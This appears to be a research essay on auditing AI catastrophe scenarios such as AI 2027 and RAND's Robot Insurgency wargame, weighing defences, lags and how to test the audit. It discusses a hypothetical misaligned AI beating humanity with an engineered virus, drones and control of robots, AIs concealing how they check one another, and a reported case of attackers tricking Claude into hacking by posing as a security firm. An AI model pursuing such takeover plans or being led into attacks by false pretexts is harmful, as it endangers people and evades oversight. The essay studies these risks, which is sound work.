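Lukas Finnveden suggests that a government might want several companies to supply its military AI, which would leave different units running different systems. Kokotajlo doubts that the government in his story would do this, because it would slow the race with China, officials had decided in late 2027 that OpenBrain's AI was safe, and Agent-5 would lobby against it.

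The second-best AI would also have to be trustworthy, or at least open to a deal. Eli Lifland thinks people's ability to evaluate an AI's alignment in 2028 matters more than their ability to build an aligned one. To stay hidden, the AIs would have to keep people from discovering how they check one another. Lifland expects a superintelligence to manage that, but thinks it might constrain an AI only somewhat better than humans. Tom Davidson adds that people could get an AI's help in exchange for few resources if it gained little from each extra unit. Buterin's picture therefore looks most plausible before the leading AIs are very far ahead.

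Buterin expects installation to keep pace with factory building. The world has roughly 2 billion homes. If a robot can equip one home a day, the 30 million or so robots that the story's growth rate implies by mid-2030 would finish in about 67 days, while 1 million robots would take five and a half years. The second-best AI therefore needs a large share of the robots, which it wouldn't get just by being almost as clever as Consensus-1.

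Equipping homes also requires each owner's cooperation, whereas the factories in *AI 2027* are built in special zones where governments have waived the rules and an AI plans everything. Offices, schools and trains would be faster to equip, but covering only those wouldn't stop a disease as contagious as measles.

The attacker could also change its plan. A commenter called Viliam suggests that the AI could design a virus that certain filters miss, then sell everyone those filters. It could also list the people with better protection, send drones after them, and make preparing for disaster look foolish. Viliam says anyone could come up with a plan like this in five minutes. Buterin anticipates some of it, since he expects genetic sequencing to detect even germs that are dangerous only in combination, but he doesn't consider an attacker that makes the sequencers.

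### Robot Insurgency with hindsight

RAND began running Robot Insurgency in spring 2025 and set it in late 2025 to early 2026. The instruction from Smith and colleagues was that technology and vulnerabilities would stay much the same, and people can now check whether they did.

Attackers' tools changed a lot. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length, in human working time, of the hacking tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. From May 2025 to January 2026, the length would have doubled at the slower rate and more than tripled at the faster one. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, 2025 was the first year in which a model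 completed an expert-level hacking task.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real attack that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers tricked Claude into trying to break into about 30 companies and government agencies, partly by telling it that it worked for a security firm. Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. The break-ins succeeded in a small number of cases, and Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret. Most people in spring 2025 expected much less of AI, but this is still far from agents seizing the world's factories with no human help.

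Defenders got new tools in the same months. In August 2025, the seven finalists in a DARPA contest ran their AI systems on 54 million lines of real code containing 63 planted flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws, which would make the shares 77% and 61%, and later corrected the number to 63. Teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, at about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and four teams released their systems free of charge that month.

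By the following March the finalists had found another 83 flaws in important software, according to Cybersecurity Dive. *SoK* (2026), a review of the contest, describes the teams' technical advances and the limitations that researchers have yet to overcome.

American institutions moved the other way. By autumn 2025, nearly 1,000 people had left CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, and almost all its senior leaders had resigned or announced that they would, according to Stanford CIS (2025). A law that protected companies when they shared information about attacks also lapsed that autumn. In February 2026, CISA expected to keep about a third of its staff at work during a partial government shutdown, according to Defense One's *CISA to furlough most of its workforce under impending DHS shutdown* (2026).

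RAND's instruction was therefore roughly right about equipment already in place, since there is no sign that many water companies had installed DARPA's tools by January 2026. But it was wrong about the tools available to either side. It also overstated what the government could do, if players pictured CISA as it was before the departures.

The espionage case is also relevant to the players' most urgent request, a quick way to identify an attacker. Anthropic took about ten days to map the operation, using Claude to sort through the data. It could do this because the attackers were using its own service, which supports the players who wanted a partnership with AI companies. Such a partnership would help much less against agents running on stolen computers, because no company would have their logs.

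The shared timeline check also finds that RAND's report gives the game two conflicting dates. The general format places events 12 to 18 months after spring 2025, or spring to autumn 2026, which is several months later than the dates in the scenario summary. The difference matters because "no significant change" was a tolerable simplification for January 2026 but a poor one for that summer. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, and both substantially beat AISI's two trends. A version of Mythos Preview also completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before.

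### Methods that nobody can foresee

Abram Demski's reply to Buterin is the most serious objection to this kind of audit. He thinks a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any plan a human could suggest. If he is right, showing that one plan fails would prove very little.

A simple calculation supports him. Suppose an AI has five independent ways to defeat humanity, each with a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 67%. If defenders block one completely, that chance falls only to 59%. A general defense, such as backup power or secure communications, would help more. If it halved each method's chance of working, the chance that at least one works would fall to 41%.

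In discussing its own story, the AI Futures Project similarly compares guessing the strategy of an AI that is better than any human to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. It chose to be specific anyway, because ending the story with an abstract claim that the AI finds a way to win would have lost much of the project's value.

That is a good reason to write the details, but it limits what they can prove. If the plague in *AI 2027* only stands in for some unknown method, Buterin doesn't refute the scenario by arguing that the plague could be stopped, and the plague isn't evidence that humanity would lose. The scenario then depends on the general argument that a misaligned AI far cleverer than everyone else, with no rival, would find some way to win. That argument may well be right, but the audit can't refute it, so readers have to judge it directly by asking how much cleverer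 the AI would be and what it would control. Another commenter, Gavin Runeblade, suspects that arguments about methods are often really about how much smarter the AI would be.

In the chess comparison, most people can predict that the computer will beat them without predicting a single move, but only from an ordinary starting position. If the computer starts without its queen and rooks, a decent club player should win. An auditor can examine the starting position in a catastrophe scenario too, and ask why the AI has robots, factories and the government's trust while its opponents have almost nothing, even if nobody can foresee how the AI will use these advantages. The comparison is less reassuring if a real superintelligence can also invent new technologies, as it might, because that would be like adding new pieces to the board.

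### A weak defence on purpose

Some scenario designers make the sides unequal on purpose. A wargame can use a helpless defender to expose weaknesses, just as engineers overload a bridge to find out which part gives way. The US Federal Reserve similarly tests banks against a hypothetical recession that it says is not a forecast.

Robot Insurgency is partly such a test. Smith and colleagues chose to "lean into" the risk of losing control of AI because the harm could be very large, though they say it is unclear how that might happen. Marking the game down for this would miss its purpose, since its list of missing capabilities would be useful even if the attack it describes never became possible.

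A designer who does this should label the assumption, for example: "We gave defenders the tools of 2025 to find out what they would miss. The result doesn't predict who would win." The label has to appear beside the findings as well as in the description of the method, because a journalist who quotes the players' doubts about an effective response without it presents a stress test as a forecast.

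Even a deliberate worst case can be too harsh to be useful. If the attack destroys everything no matter what defences are in place, players can't learn which defences were worth buying.

### Real defenders can fail the audit too

Defense may not keep pace with attack, so an auditor shouldn't assume that both sides advance together. Some viruses have no vaccine, and being able to build a bomb doesn't mean being able to protect a city from one. The checks allow for this because they require a cause for each difference between the sides, not an equal result. However, a careless auditor could easily mark a scenario down because its defenders lose.

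CISA, the US civilian cyber agency, is an awkward example for the audit. A scenario written in 2024 might have had AI get much better at hacking, and the United States respond by letting CISA shrink, even though officials knew about the improvement. Unless it gave a reason, the scenario would have failed the adaptation check, because people with a warning, a motive and the means to act do the opposite of what the warning calls for. Most reviewers would have called it contrived, but something very like it then happened.

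A failed check therefore shows that an author hasn't explained something. An auditor who treats it as evidence that events won't happen as described will sometimes be badly wrong. The 2024 author could have passed by adding a sentence about budget cuts, and readers could then have argued about how likely the cuts were.

### Choosing the lag to suit the answer

Auditors can also get the result they want by choosing which estimates to use. AISI's estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking range from four to ten months, depending on the date and the test. Suppose defenders depend on open models, need two months to build a repair, and need 12 months to install it everywhere. If the attack comes a year after the first closed model with the necessary skill, half their systems will be protected if the lag is four months, but none will be if it is ten.

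An auditor has even more room to choose the pace of progress. Over two years, a doubling time of eight months makes the length of hacking tasks grow eightfold, while 4.7 months makes it grow 34-fold. Someone who wants the attacker to look frightening can use the 4.7-month figure for the attacker and an old survey for the hospitals.

Auditors should choose their lags before they read the scenario, publish the range they considered and report whether the ending changes within it. This makes it harder to adjust a lag after seeing how it affects the ending, but it won't remove the bias entirely, because someone still has to decide which measurements are relevant.

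### Consistent and still wrong

A scenario can pass every check and still never happen, because the checks only compare its parts with one another. Both sides might have technology from the same date, with sensible lags and alert defenders, while the assumed rate of AI progress is wrong. Only outside evidence can show whether such assumptions are true.

Fixing a story by adding explanations can also make it less probable than the original. If an author adds five independent explanations that each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 33%. Or suppose hospitals might fall behind through regulation, lack of money or a secret model, with a 10% chance of each and no overlap. A story in which hospitals fall behind, but which leaves the cause open, has a 30% chance of being right on that point. If the author names regulation as the cause, the chance falls to 10%.

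Authors can partly avoid this problem by naming the most likely cause and saying which others would work as well. A well-explained story lets readers see what they would have to believe, but auditors shouldn't treat it as more likely for that reason.

### How to test the audit

Nobody has shown that two people who apply these checks would get the same marks, and that would be the easiest thing to test. Researchers could collect 20 scenarios, include several that favour defenders, and have raters mark them without conferring. With six checks, each rater would give 120 marks. Some agreement happens by chance, so researchers usually correct for it with a score called Cohen's kappa:

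kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Two raters who agree on 84 of the 120 marks agree 70% of the time. If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, kappa is 0.5, which most researchers would call moderate. Comparing raters who fear AI catastrophe with raters who don't is more revealing. If those who fear it agree closely with one another but not with the others, the marks mostly reflect what the raters already believed.

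Raters can agree and still be wrong, because they can share a mistake. DARPA's contest suggests testing their accuracy with planted faults. A researcher could take ten of the 20 stories, delete the reason why defenders lack some tool without telling the raters, and count how many deletions they find. The unaltered stories are just as important, because a rater who marked every story as faulty would catch every planted fault.

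Excursions could then show whether the faults matter. The reruns of Robot Insurgency that Smith and colleagues plan are close to the right experiment, as long as only the defenders' technology changes. Shenk and colleagues ran their scenario ten times, so RAND can run one often enough to try this. It could randomly assign five groups to the original game and five to the version with stronger defenders, and keep both scripts fixed. The game has no winner, so the researchers would need to choose in advance which result to compare, such as whether the group recommends moving forces towards Taiwan.

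Ten groups would be enough to detect only a large effect. A split of five to none would be convincing, but if four of the five original groups moved forces and only one of the other five did, a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in five.

Finding out whether audited scenarios make better forecasts would take years. The AI Futures Project hopes that concrete predictions will let people check later who was right. Auditors could make checkable predictions too, by publishing which gaps they expect defenders to close and when. An auditor who had done this for Robot Insurgency in spring 2025 might have predicted that defenders would get their own AI tools within a year, which they did. But the auditor probably wouldn't have predicted that CISA would lose so many of the people who could have helped defenders use those tools.
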